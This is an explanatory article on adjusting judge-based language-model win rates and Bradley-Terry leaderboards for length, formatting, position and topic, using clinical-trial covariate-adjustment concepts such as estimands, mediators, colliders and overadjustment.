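# Adjusting judge-based model comparisons for length, format and other covariates

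## How judges compare models, and what adjustment means in a clinical trial

People often give language models, the programs behind chatbots, tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing a cover letter or giving travel advice. Evaluators compare models on these tasks by preference. They give two models the same request, called the prompt, show both answers to a judge (a person or another language model), and record which answer the judge prefers. Several of the best-known public leaderboards are based on tallies of these preferences.

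Judges react to both the content and the appearance of an answer, so a long answer with headings and bullet points can beat a short one that is just as good. Many evaluators therefore adjust their tallies statistically for length and formatting. Medical statisticians have been adjusting comparisons of treatments for about a century. Much of what they know also applies to comparing language models, but one part does not, and it causes most of the difficulty.

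### From one verdict to a win rate

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Model A replies in three sentences, saying to blot the stain, use cold water and a mild detergent, and dry the jumper flat. Model B gives the same advice under four headings and adds a paragraph on the chemistry of tannins and a bold warning that hot water shrinks wool. The judge, who does not know which model wrote which answer, prefers B. The evaluator gives A a score of 0, where a win would be 1 and a tie one half.

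One verdict is weak evidence, so the evaluator repeats the comparison over, say, 200 prompts. If A wins 96, ties 20 and loses 84, its win rate is (96 + 10) / 200, or 53%. This counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, the convention that the research group LMSYS described in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on its public leaderboard. Others drop ties, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) did in *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of the French government's leaderboard Compar:IA. Here that would give 96 / 180, or 53.3%.

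On these public sites, or arenas, visitors are the judges. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns the models' names. Tests with a fixed list of prompts more often use a language model as judge, mainly because it is far cheaper. In both cases, the win rate is specific to the pair of models, the set of prompts and the judge, and it can change when any of them changes.

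### The Bradley-Terry model

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and an arena will have few votes on many of them. The Bradley-Terry model gets round this by giving each model a single strength, β, and predicting every contest from the difference in strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each contest is a row of data and each model has a column, which holds +1 if the model played as A, −1 if it played as B and 0 if it did not play. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so analysts set the zero point by convention, for instance by making the strengths average zero. Most adjustments in current use are added as further columns, such as the difference in length between the two answers.

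Leaderboards usually convert each model's strength, β, into a number like a chess rating. Zilinskas and colleagues give the formula as 1000 + 400β / ln(10), so a model rated 400 points above another has 10-to-1 odds of winning. For a gap of D points, the stronger model's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64% when the gap is 100 points.

Gaps among leading models tend to be much smaller than that. In the worked example that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the successor to LMSYS's leaderboard, 63 points separate first place from tenth. On the scale above, the top model would beat the tenth about 59% of the time. Fourth and ninth place are only 12 points apart, so the fourth-place model would beat the ninth about 52% of the time. A fairly weak preference among judges for an irrelevant feature could reorder models this close.

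### What judges are known to like

Human voters have a modest preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers. In about 127,000 Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer's odds of winning were 11.0% higher with a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text and 8.3% higher with the same lead in length, after adjusting for the models and the other features they measured. These differences equal roughly 18 and 14 rating points. People may not be aware of this preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of answers and found that length had the most weight of any feature in the ratings, although it did not appear in the survey of priorities.

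Language-model judges differ more among themselves. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold and bullets. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators, on a subsample of only 30 pairs, chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. On pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter text.

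Stronger judges may show less of this preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen judges and found a marked preference for elaboration in several cheap ones and very little in the frontier models, though it tested some of those on only one to three sets of items. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, picked the more elaborate of two equally informative answers every time. It also penalized obvious filler, so it was rewarding the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

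A larger audit seems to contradict these findings. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models of early 2026, on the benchmark MT-Bench, and found that all correlations between length difference and verdict were below 0.011. The correlation for Llama 3.3 70B, whose result in Soumik's test was +0.44, was 0.0011. The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Soumik held content roughly constant, whereas Norman and colleagues used the benchmark answers unchanged, so a judge's preference for length could be offset if the longer answers happened to be worse. A near-zero correlation on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't affect a judge's verdicts.

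Some judges also favour the first or second answer because of its position. In the same audit, the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which asked judges which of two texts was easier to understand, found this effect mostly in close pairs, where the judge has little else to base a choice on. Long answers can also produce it in strong judges. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the researchers swapped the order. Compar:IA's human voters showed no such preference, with the first answer winning 49.94% of the time.

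### Adjustment in a randomized trial

A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. A baseline covariate is a fact about the patient, such as age or disease severity, that is related to the outcome and recorded before assignment. Trials adjust for these covariates to estimate the treatment effect more precisely. Morris, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*, stress that a properly randomized trial does not need adjustment to remove systematic bias, because randomization has already done that.

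In this invented example, six patients with high blood pressure receive a placebo and six receive a drug. The numbers are systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury.

| Placebo: before | Placebo: after | Drug: before | Drug: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 143 | 141 | 123 |
| 145 | 136 | 146 | 136 |
| 150 | 149 | 152 | 142 |
| 160 | 149 | 159 | 136 |
| 165 | 165 | 166 | 145 |
| 170 | 158 | 172 | 158 |
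| **Mean 155** | **150** | **156** | **140** |

The unadjusted effect is the difference between the two "after" means, which is −10. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −24.2 to +4.2. The interval is wide because there are so few patients, and it includes zero, so the drug may have no effect. But much of the scatter in the "after" columns is unrelated to the drug, because patients who started high mostly finished high.

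Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, takes that predictable part out. It fits the regression

after = a + τ × drug + γ × before + error

where "drug" is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest, and τ is the treatment effect. The fitted γ is 0.80, so each extra point of starting pressure predicts 0.80 extra points at the end. The drug group happened to start one point higher, and the estimate moves from −10 to −10 − 0.80 × 1 = −10.8. The interval shrinks much more, to between −18.4 and −3.2. The effect is about the same as before and the interval is little more than half as wide, because the typical scatter around the prediction has fallen from 11 points to under 6.

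Starting and finishing pressure correlate at 0.86 within the two groups, which is unusually high. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, most correlations between patients' own reports at baseline and at follow-up lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The saving in patients is roughly the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 allows a trial to recruit 25% fewer. In *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 50 trials and found that adjustment cut the variance of the estimate by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. Adjustment raised the estimates about as often as it lowered them, as expected if it introduces no bias. A judge's verdict is close to a yes-or-no outcome, so 4.6% is the better guide to how much adjustment can help an evaluator.

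Stratification uses the same information more crudely, by splitting the twelve patients at a starting pressure of 155 and comparing drug with placebo within each half. The effect is −9 in the milder half and −11 in the more severe half. Weighting the halves equally gives −10, with an interval from −22.0 to +2.0. This is narrower than the unadjusted interval but wider than ANCOVA's, because a two-way split ignores the difference between starting at 140 and starting at 150. However, stratification doesn't assume a linear relationship between pressure before and after treatment, and its weights are explicit. For a population in which three-quarters of patients are mild cases, the same data give 0.75 × (−9) + 0.25 × (−11) = −9.5.

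### Prompts as patients

The vocabulary of trials translates to model evaluation almost term by term.

| Clinical trial | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Treatment | Which model answers |
| Outcome | The judge's verdict |
| Treatment effect | How far the win rate lies from 50% |
| Baseline covariate | Pre-answer covariate: topic, language, order of presentation |
| Measurement taken after treatment | Post-answer covariate: length, headings, bold text, lists |

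The comparison with the trial above is imperfect because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, whereas both models answer every prompt. When two models answer the same fixed list of prompts, neither can get easier prompts than the other. Topic still matters if one model's advantage depends on it. A model that wins 70% of coding prompts and 45% of the rest has a win rate of 57.5% when coding makes up half the list, but 50% when it makes up a fifth. Stratifying by topic shows this dependence.

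Presentation order is a pre-answer covariate because the evaluator sets it, either by a coin flip or by showing every pair in both orders, and neither model can influence it. The same is true of topic and language. Adjusting for features like these corresponds to an adjustment that trial statisticians make routinely.

Length and formatting differ from baseline covariates because the model under test produces them. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) limits the term "baseline covariate" to information collected before randomization. Suppose that the outcome for the blood pressure drug is now stroke within five years, and that the drug prevents strokes by lowering pressure. An analyst who adjusts for pressure six months into treatment is comparing patients on the drug with placebo patients who reached the same pressure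 without it. The drug will look nearly useless because the analysis has removed the benefit that comes from lowering pressure, which statisticians call overadjustment. The comparison is also unfair, because placebo patients whose pressure is low at six months were probably healthier to begin with, and randomization does not balance groups that form after treatment starts. Under a European guideline adopted by Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2024), trialists should therefore keep variables measured after randomization out of the primary analysis.

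An evaluator cannot simply copy the trial rule against adjusting for variables measured after treatment. Model B's answer about the jumper was longer partly because it included a warning about hot water that the user needed, and partly because it discussed tannins, which the user didn't need to know about. A regression on word count treats both additions alike, so adjusting for length risks removing credit for the warning, while leaving length alone lets a judge like GPT-4o-mini reward the discussion of tannins. The two best-known corrections, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's style control, deliberately adjust for length and formatting even though these are post-answer covariates, comparable to blood pressure at six months in a trial, which a statistician would refuse to adjust for.

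## Deciding what question the adjusted win rate should answer

Trial statisticians don't adjust for blood pressure at six months because they usually want to know how much the drug helps by any route. To learn whether the drug also prevents strokes in some way unrelated to blood pressure, they would have to include the six-month reading in the analysis somehow. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the trial rule applies until they have decided what quantity the win rate should measure, which statisticians call the estimand.

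### Estimand first, method second

The rule comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug regulators. The FDA quotes ICH's 1998 guideline E9, which cautions against adjusting for covariates measured after randomization because "they could be affected by ...". In 2019 ICH adopted an addendum, *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials*, under which trialists should first describe an estimand that reflects the clinical question and then align the analysis with it.

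Suppose that some patients in a trial of a new painkiller also take ibuprofen. A trialist can ask how much pain patients have on the drug, whatever else they take, or how much they would have had without ibuprofen. A doctor deciding what to prescribe probably cares about the first question, while a pharmacologist may want to know what the new drug does alone. The two questions can have different correct answers in the same trial. GMP News' *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process*, a trade report on the draft, stresses that the estimand comes first, so the choice of estimator, meaning the calculation, should not determine it.

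Adding a length column to a Bradley-Terry regression takes only a line or two of code, so people comparing language models can easily work in the wrong order, producing a new ranking first and asking what it measures afterwards.

### Three answers from one set of verdicts

In an invented comparison, models A and B answer the same 200 science homework questions, and the judge prefers A on 130 of them, with no ties. A's answers are longer on nearly every question because A writes out correct intermediate steps that B skips, and because it adds padding, restating the question at the start and wishing the student luck at the end. Suppose we could know that A won 20 of its 130 questions only because of the steps, and another 10 only because of the padding.

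The overall preference is the plain win rate, 130 / 200 = 65%. It reflects everything about A's answers that influenced the judge, including padding. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may well want this number if the judge's preferences resemble the customers'.

The equal-length preference is the win rate A would have if it had to keep to B's word count. A would have no room for the steps or the padding, so it would lose all 30 of those wins and finish at 100 / 200 = 50%. This number suits a product that limits answer length, such as a voice assistant that has to answer in two sentences.

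The warranted preference is the win rate a model would have if the judge rewarded an answer's content but not its length itself. A keeps the 20 wins that came from the steps and loses the 10 that came from padding, which leaves 120 / 200 = 60%. Most people who ask which model is better, and who suspect the judge favors long answers, probably want this number.

The equal-length preference is a controlled direct effect. Course notes from the University of Washington (2021) define this by imagining that an experimenter can set both the treatment and the mediator at will:

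CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

Here Y(1, m) is the outcome with the treatment and the mediator set to m, Y(0, m) is the outcome without the treatment at the same m, and E is the average over the population. For language models, the treatment is which model answers and m is the length. The definition gives a separate value for each m. Two models may do equally well at 30 words but very differently at 500, where one of them has no more useful content to add, so an equal-length preference is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the length.

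The result also depends on how the answers are made equal in length. Instead of cutting A's answers, an editor could pad B's with empty sentences until the lengths matched. A would keep its steps, B's padding would offset A's, and A would win 60% of the time. "If both answers had the same length" therefore describes at least two experiments, whose results differ by ten points in this example.

The warranted preference is what *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls a path-specific effect, which includes only the influence that travels along certain paths. It is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because the analyst needs to know which words were steps and which were padding, which a word count doesn't show.

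### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For a comparison between two models, the main arrows are:

- model → content (what the answer gets right, explains or leaves out)
- content → verdict
- content → length (correct steps take up space)
- model → length (a habit of padding, or of brevity)
- length → verdict (the judge's taste for long or short answers as such)
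- prompt → content, length and verdict

The overall preference includes every path from model to verdict, while the warranted preference includes only the path model → content → verdict. A word limit removes the direct effect of length on the verdict, but it also forces content out of the answer, which is why the equal-length preference in the homework example is 50% and not 60%.

Three terms describe a variable's position in such a diagram. A confounder affects both which treatment a subject gets and the outcome. If an evaluator gave A mostly easy prompts and B mostly hard ones, difficulty would be a confounder, and failing to adjust for it would make A look better than it is. A mediator lies on a path from the treatment to the outcome, as length does in model → length → verdict. A collider has arrows coming into it from two or more causes. Length is also a collider, because the model's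 habits, the content and the prompt all affect it.

Length cannot be a confounder in the strict sense, because the model is chosen before it writes the answer, so the answer's length cannot affect that choice. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call length a confounder in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced style control, though they concede that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat it as an "undesirable" mediator, which fits the causal order better. The distinction matters because adjusting for a mediator changes the effect being estimated, whereas an analyst should adjust for a confounder whatever effect they want to estimate.

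### How adjusting for length removes quality

Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define overadjustment bias as control for a variable on the causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a "descending proxy", a measurable consequence of such a variable. Length is a descending proxy of content, and their algebra for this case shows that adjusting for length can bias the comparison even when length has no effect on the judge's verdict.

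Suppose that better content wins verdicts, that better content takes more words, and that length has no influence of its own. In a simple linear version:

content = b × model + noise

length = k × content + noise

verdict = d × content + noise

If the three noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1, the total effect of the model on the verdict is b × d. When the analyst adds length to the regression, the coefficient on the model shrinks to

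b × d / (1 + k²)

The adjustment removes half of a real difference in quality when k = 1 and four-fifths when k = 2. The regression attributes part of the effect of good content to length, because length is the only proxy for content in the data. The loss grows as length tracks content more closely. Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce it, because it is bias rather than sampling error.

Their medical example uses about 10 million American births. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely to die in their first 28 days as other babies, and the ratio fell to 2.03 when the researchers stratified by birth weight. An analyst could read the fall as a correction or as overadjustment. Schisterman and colleagues think overadjustment is plausible, because smoking may impair fetal development, which affects both weight and survival, but they stress that one cannot tell from the data alone.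 Similarly, if a model drops five places on a leaderboard after length adjustment, the drop alone doesn't show whether the model lost credit for padding or for correct steps.

Overadjustment can also enlarge a difference. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because it removed the protection that education gives by reducing smoking. Similarly, if a judge penalizes long answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 slightly did in Soumik's test, adjusting for length would remove the penalty on a long-winded model and raise its score above the judge's overall preference for it.

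Smit and colleagues also point out that whether an adjustment counts as overadjustment depends on the estimand. An evaluator who wants to compare models at equal length has to remove the effect of length, but it is an error to remove it and then report the result as overall preference.

### How adjusting can create a difference

An evaluator who does want a comparison net of length faces a further problem, because length is a collider. Suppose models C and D are equally good and the judge is indifferent to length. They answer 200 prompts. On half of them C happens to include a useful point that D misses, and on the other half D includes one that C misses. The extra point takes 100 words, and the judge prefers the answer that has it 80% of the time. C also opens every answer with a 100-word restatement of the question, which the judge ignores.

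| | Prompts | C's length minus D's | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has the extra point | 100 | +200 words | 80 |
| D has the extra point | 100 | 0 words | 20 |
| All prompts | 200 | | 100 |

C's win rate is 50%, as it should be. But the answers are equally long only where D has the extra point, and C wins 20% of those pairs. A logistic regression with a column for length difference also predicts 20% at equal length. If an editor deleted C's restatements, C would still win 50%, because the restatements don't affect this judge's verdicts. Selecting pairs that happen to be equally long is therefore different from making pairs equally long. When C's answer is no longer than D's despite the restatement, that is a sign that C's answer has less content.

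VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes a randomized trial where this kind of bias gave an absurd result. Patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy had fewer symptoms of depression three months later, and they were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. A regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressant use made antidepressants look harmful and the direct effect of therapy look larger than its total effect. VanderWeele attributes this to people in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement, being more likely to take the drugs. Randomizing therapy had balanced those circumstances between the two treatment groups, but not between patients who took antidepressants and patients who didn't. A leaderboard could go wrong in the same way if hard prompts lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Length would then appear to lower a model's win rate, and the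 adjustment would raise the scores of wordy models to compensate.

VanderWeele lists four conditions for reading ordinary regression estimates as direct and indirect effects. There must be no uncontrolled confounding between exposure and outcome, exposure and mediator, or mediator and outcome, and the exposure must not affect any confounder of the mediator and outcome. Giving both models the same prompts takes care of the first two conditions but doesn't help with the last two, because content affects both length and verdict, most evaluations don't measure it, and the model produces it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for style control, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning question, which can make an answer both longer and better.

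*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) shows why conclusions drawn after adjusting for length should be cautious. The researchers removed an internal direction associated with empathy from Gemma, Google's open model, and scored its answers with a language-model judge and a separate classifier. The judge's scores for cognitive empathy fell, but most of the fall disappeared after adjustment for length and prompt. The classifier, which does not reward length, showed a fall of 0.199 before adjusting for length and 0.193 after. The researchers based their conclusion on the classifier. They also noted that, because the intervention itself affected length, adjusting for length could not rule out other changes it had caused.

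### Is a longer answer a cost or a service?

How far the equal-length preference departs from the warranted preference depends on what the extra words usually contain, and people disagree about that.

There is a good case for treating length as a distortion. Longer answers take more time to read. Padding is also easy to produce, so if judges favor it, developers who train models to win their verdicts will get more of it, whether or not they intend to. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to favor elaboration is the sort of bias a correction ought to undo.

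The opposing view is that judges mostly reward content rather than length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer but lowered its win rate below the original's 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked for more detail, the new answers beat the originals, and when they asked for less, the new answers lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in the answer. They measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is, and unpredictable text is not always useful. But the result for repeated answers doesn't depend on that measure, and it is hard to explain if judges simply prefer longer answers.

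A judge can prefer padded answers and still prefer complete answers to cut-off ones. Soumik also gave the five judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was a cut-off version of it. Each judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padded answers.

Experts' verdicts on long documents are no easier to interpret. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. The better-made document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so those verdicts alone are very little help in telling whether the lawyers were rewarding quality or length. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of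 the lawyers gave 300 verdicts on pairs they had already seen in the original form. Their preference for the better-made document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths reversed only the contribution of length, the preference with length balanced is the midpoint of those figures, 57.0%. Of the overall 20.3-point advantage over an even split, 13.3 points are then associated with length and 7.0 points remain (95% interval 0.7 to 13.2). Yang and colleagues decline to call the 13.3 points bias, because longer documents may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than the length. In the terms of the homework example, 70.3% is the overall preference and 57.0% is one version of the equal-length preference. The warranted preference could be close to either, depending on how much of what the lawyers rewarded was analysis that a client would want.

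There is a strong case against equating "adjusted for length" with "quality". The equal-length preference is a sensible target where space is scarce. Elsewhere it is at best one end of a range containing the warranted preference. In the homework example, the warranted 60% lies between the equal-length 50% and the overall 65%, and the same ordering will hold whenever useful content and padding both favour the wordier model. The warranted figure can fall outside that range if the judge dislikes length, or if unmeasured content has biased the adjustment, as it did for C and D.

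### Classifying a proposed covariate

Length is only one of the features that evaluators might add to a regression. Li and colleagues suggest that style features could even include words associated with refusal, and nothing in the software would prevent someone from adding a column for correctness. Four questions sort the candidates:

1. Could either model have changed the feature? If not, it is a pre-answer covariate, and adjusting for it is compatible with all three targets.
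2. Would a well-informed user care about the feature for its own sake? If so, it is part of what the win rate should measure, and the evaluator should leave it alone.
3. Could an editor change the feature without touching the content? The easier this is, the less real quality an adjustment will remove.
4. Does anything unrecorded plausibly affect both the feature and the verdict? If it does, a regression may give the wrong answer even for the equal-length preference.

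| Covariate | Can the model change it? | What an adjustment takes out | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (shown first or second) | No | The judge's preference for one position | Adjust |
| Topic of the prompt | No | Differences in the mix of prompts | Adjust or stratify |
| Length | Yes | Padding, and content that takes space | Adjust only if equal length is the stated target |
| Bold text | Yes | Mostly decoration, sometimes useful emphasis | Adjust if the stated target excludes formatting |
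| Refusal | Yes | Unhelpfulness, or a correct decision to decline | Don't adjust; stratify by type of prompt |
| Correctness | Yes | Quality itself | Don't adjust |

Topic is safe to adjust for only if the evaluator labels it from the prompt alone. In a multi-turn conversation, the user's second message is partly a reaction to the model's first answer, so a topic label based on the whole conversation is a post-answer covariate.

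One recognized exception covers post-answer covariates that stand in for missing pre-answer ones. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) discussed observational studies, where omitting such a variable can bias the estimate just as including it can. Rosenbaum concluded that adjustment may be advisable if the variable is a plausible surrogate for something relevant that nobody observed before treatment, as when test scores from the second year of high school stand in for scores from before high school. Adjustment may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to change much. In both cases, the analyst will typically have to check how the conclusion varies with the assumed effect of treatment on that variable. Evaluators seldom need this exception, since they can usually read the topic or difficulty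 directly from the prompt.

Bold text differs from length on the third question. An editor can remove the bolding from an answer without changing a word, so the preference with equal formatting should be close to the warranted preference. The two still differ where bolding helps the reader, as in the warning about hot water and wool.

Declining a request is a decision about content, though it can look like style because a few stock phrases identify it. Suppose a model refuses a fifth of harmless medical questions and loses nearly all of those contests. Including refusal as a covariate would attribute those losses to refusing rather than to the model, which would then appear as good as a rival that answers. An evaluator who worries that judges penalize refusals even of dangerous requests can label the prompts as harmless or dangerous and report the win rate for each group. This uses only a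 covariate that is fixed before the models answer.

Correctness is the clearest example of a variable to leave out. It may well predict verdicts better than anything else in the table, so predictive power is a poor reason to include a variable. Adjusting for correctness would estimate the judge's preference between answers that are equally right or equally wrong. Although that estimate is useful for studying the judge's stylistic preferences, it would be a very misleading basis for ranking models.

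## Adjusting for features fixed before the models answer

Neither model can influence a prompt's topic, difficulty or language, or the order in which the judge sees the answers, so methods from randomized trials apply to these features with few changes. But adjustment achieves less here than a trial statistician might expect, because both models can answer the same prompts.

### What trial statisticians recommend

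The FDA accepts an unadjusted primary analysis, but it expects adjustment for baseline covariates to narrow the confidence interval in most trials. It recommends prognostic covariates, meaning those that strongly predict the outcome, and suggests looking for them in earlier studies. Trialists should use few covariates relative to the number of patients and name them before seeing any comparative results. Trialists may use two covariates that overlap, such as body weight and body mass index, but a second covariate usually helps more if it adds new information.

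Many trials randomize patients separately within strata, such as hospitals or stages of disease, so that each stratum has the intended split between treatments. The FDA advises including the strata in the regression and computing a standard error that accounts for the stratification. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and ignoring the stratification tends to overstate it. Similar reasoning applies when an evaluator fixes the number of prompts on each topic in advance.

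The default standard error in most software assumes that the regression model is correct. The FDA accepts this standard error for trials with two groups of equal size. For other trials, the FDA recommends considering a robust alternative such as the Huber-White "sandwich" estimator, which uses each subject's actual distance from the prediction instead of assuming the same scatter for everyone.

This caution goes back to Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*. The usual regression assumes that the outcome rises in a straight line with the covariate and that the treatment helps everyone equally, but randomization ensures neither. Freedman showed that when these assumptions fail, the adjusted estimate is biased. The bias is minor in large trials because it shrinks in proportion to the sample size, while the standard error shrinks only with its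 square root. Even in large trials, however, adjustment can make the estimate less precise, and the usual standard error can be too large or too small. In one of Freedman's examples, with three treatments and n subjects, the true variance of the estimated difference between two of them is 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n. If outcomes under the third treatment vary less, the formula gives 5/n, although the true variance is still 6/n.

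Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, replied that one extra term solves the problem of precision in large samples:

Y = a + τT + γ(z − z̄) + δT(z − z̄) + error

T is 1 for subjects who get the treatment and 0 for the rest, z is the covariate, z̄ is its average over all subjects, and τ is the average treatment effect. The last term before the error is an interaction, absent from ANCOVA, that lets the covariate's slope differ between the two groups. Lin proved that in large samples the version with the interaction is at least as precise as the unadjusted difference, even when the true relationship is curved, and that the sandwich standard error is either right or too large. If z is a category such as topic, the formula gives the same answer as stratification, with each category weighted by its share of the sample.

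Lin gives an example of how a single shared slope goes wrong. Suppose each extra point on the covariate adds 10 to the outcome under treatment A and 2 under treatment B. With equal groups, ANCOVA's slope is about 6, so it corrects A's average too little and B's too much, and the two errors cancel. If nine-tenths of the subjects get A, the slope is about 9.2, which is nearly right for A but far too steep for B. B also needs the larger correction, because a small group's covariate average tends to be further from the overall average. ANCOVA then makes a correction of about 92 where the right one is 28.

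Lin also ran 40,000 simulated trials in which the covariate was related much more closely to the treatment effect than to the outcome, which makes adjustment difficult. The figures below are the standard deviations of the estimates.

| Share of subjects given A | Unadjusted | ANCOVA (one slope) | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

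A comparison of two models on the same prompts is like the middle row, where ANCOVA does no harm. This does not extend to an arena with dozens of models, because with more than two treatments, a shared slope can reduce precision even when all groups are the same size. Results for a third treatment affect the comparison between the other two.

In *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*, Kahan, Jairath and colleagues (2014) simulated 12 outcomes using data from eight medical studies. They chose treatment effects that an unadjusted analysis would detect 80% of the time, a power of 80%. Adjusting for one to four covariates known to predict the outcome raised power to a median of 92.6% (range 80.6% to 99.4%). Adjusting instead for three covariates of pure noise lowered power by at most 1.5 percentage points.

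That is close to a best case, since the researchers already knew which covariates were good predictors. Shao and colleagues, in their reanalysis of 50 trials, also tried a standard set of covariates that a trialist could have named in advance. For continuous outcomes, ANCOVA with this set made a non-significant result significant in 6% of comparisons and a significant result non-significant in 2%. For yes-or-no outcomes, the figures were 3% and 1%. Machine-learning methods were no more precise than simple regression, and one of them failed to produce a result in 8% to 12% of the yes-or-no comparisons.

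### When both models answer the same prompts

In the blood pressure trial, ANCOVA corrected for the difference between the groups' average starting blood pressures. When two models answer the same prompts, every feature of the prompts, measured or not, has the same average for both models, so there is no difference to correct.

The same result follows from a regression on the verdicts. Let y be 1 if model A wins a prompt and 0 if it loses, let z be any feature of the prompt, and fit

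y = α + γ(z − z̄) + error

by least squares. The fitted α is A's win rate on a prompt with an average value of z. Least squares chooses α so that the errors add up to zero. The deviations z − z̄ also add up to zero, so α must equal the plain average of y, which is the unadjusted win rate. This holds however strongly z predicts the verdict.

Suppose A wins 70% of 200 coding prompts and 50% of 300 writing prompts, with no ties. Its win rate is (140 + 150) / 500 = 58%, with or without a column for topic. What can change is the standard error. Ignoring topic, it is

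√(0.58 × 0.42 / 500) = 2.21 points

Stratifying by topic, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, gives

√(0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 2.16 points

The variance falls by about 4%, even though A's win rate differs by 20 points between the topics. It would fall less if the win rate differed less between topics. Adjusting for a feature that makes a prompt equally harder for both models doesn't reduce the variance, because the feature doesn't help predict which will win.

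Even this small gain depends on the evaluator wanting the win rate for a mix of exactly 40% coding and 60% writing. If the 500 prompts are a random draw from a larger population with an unknown mix, the share of coding prompts would vary from draw to draw. This variation adds uncertainty, so 2.21 remains the right figure. Lin makes the same point about trials, where the sandwich standard error for the regression with the interaction leaves out the chance variation in z̄ when the subjects are a sample from a wider population.

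### Pairing the scores of two models

Comparing models within each prompt gives an evaluator much of the benefit that trialists seek from adjusting for covariates. A judge does this automatically when it compares two models' answers head to head. But many benchmarks instead compare each model with a common opponent, and people then want to know whether model A's win rate against that opponent is really higher than model B's.

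Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference between the two models' scores on each question. If s_A and s_B are those scores and there are n questions, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)] / n

Treating the two averages as unrelated leaves out their covariance, which is usually positive because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. In Miller's worked example, both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/(6n) to 1/(12n). (Miller gives the reduction as a third, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) Halving the variance is a much larger reduction than adjusting for topic achieved above, and pairing requires no covariates or choice of regression.

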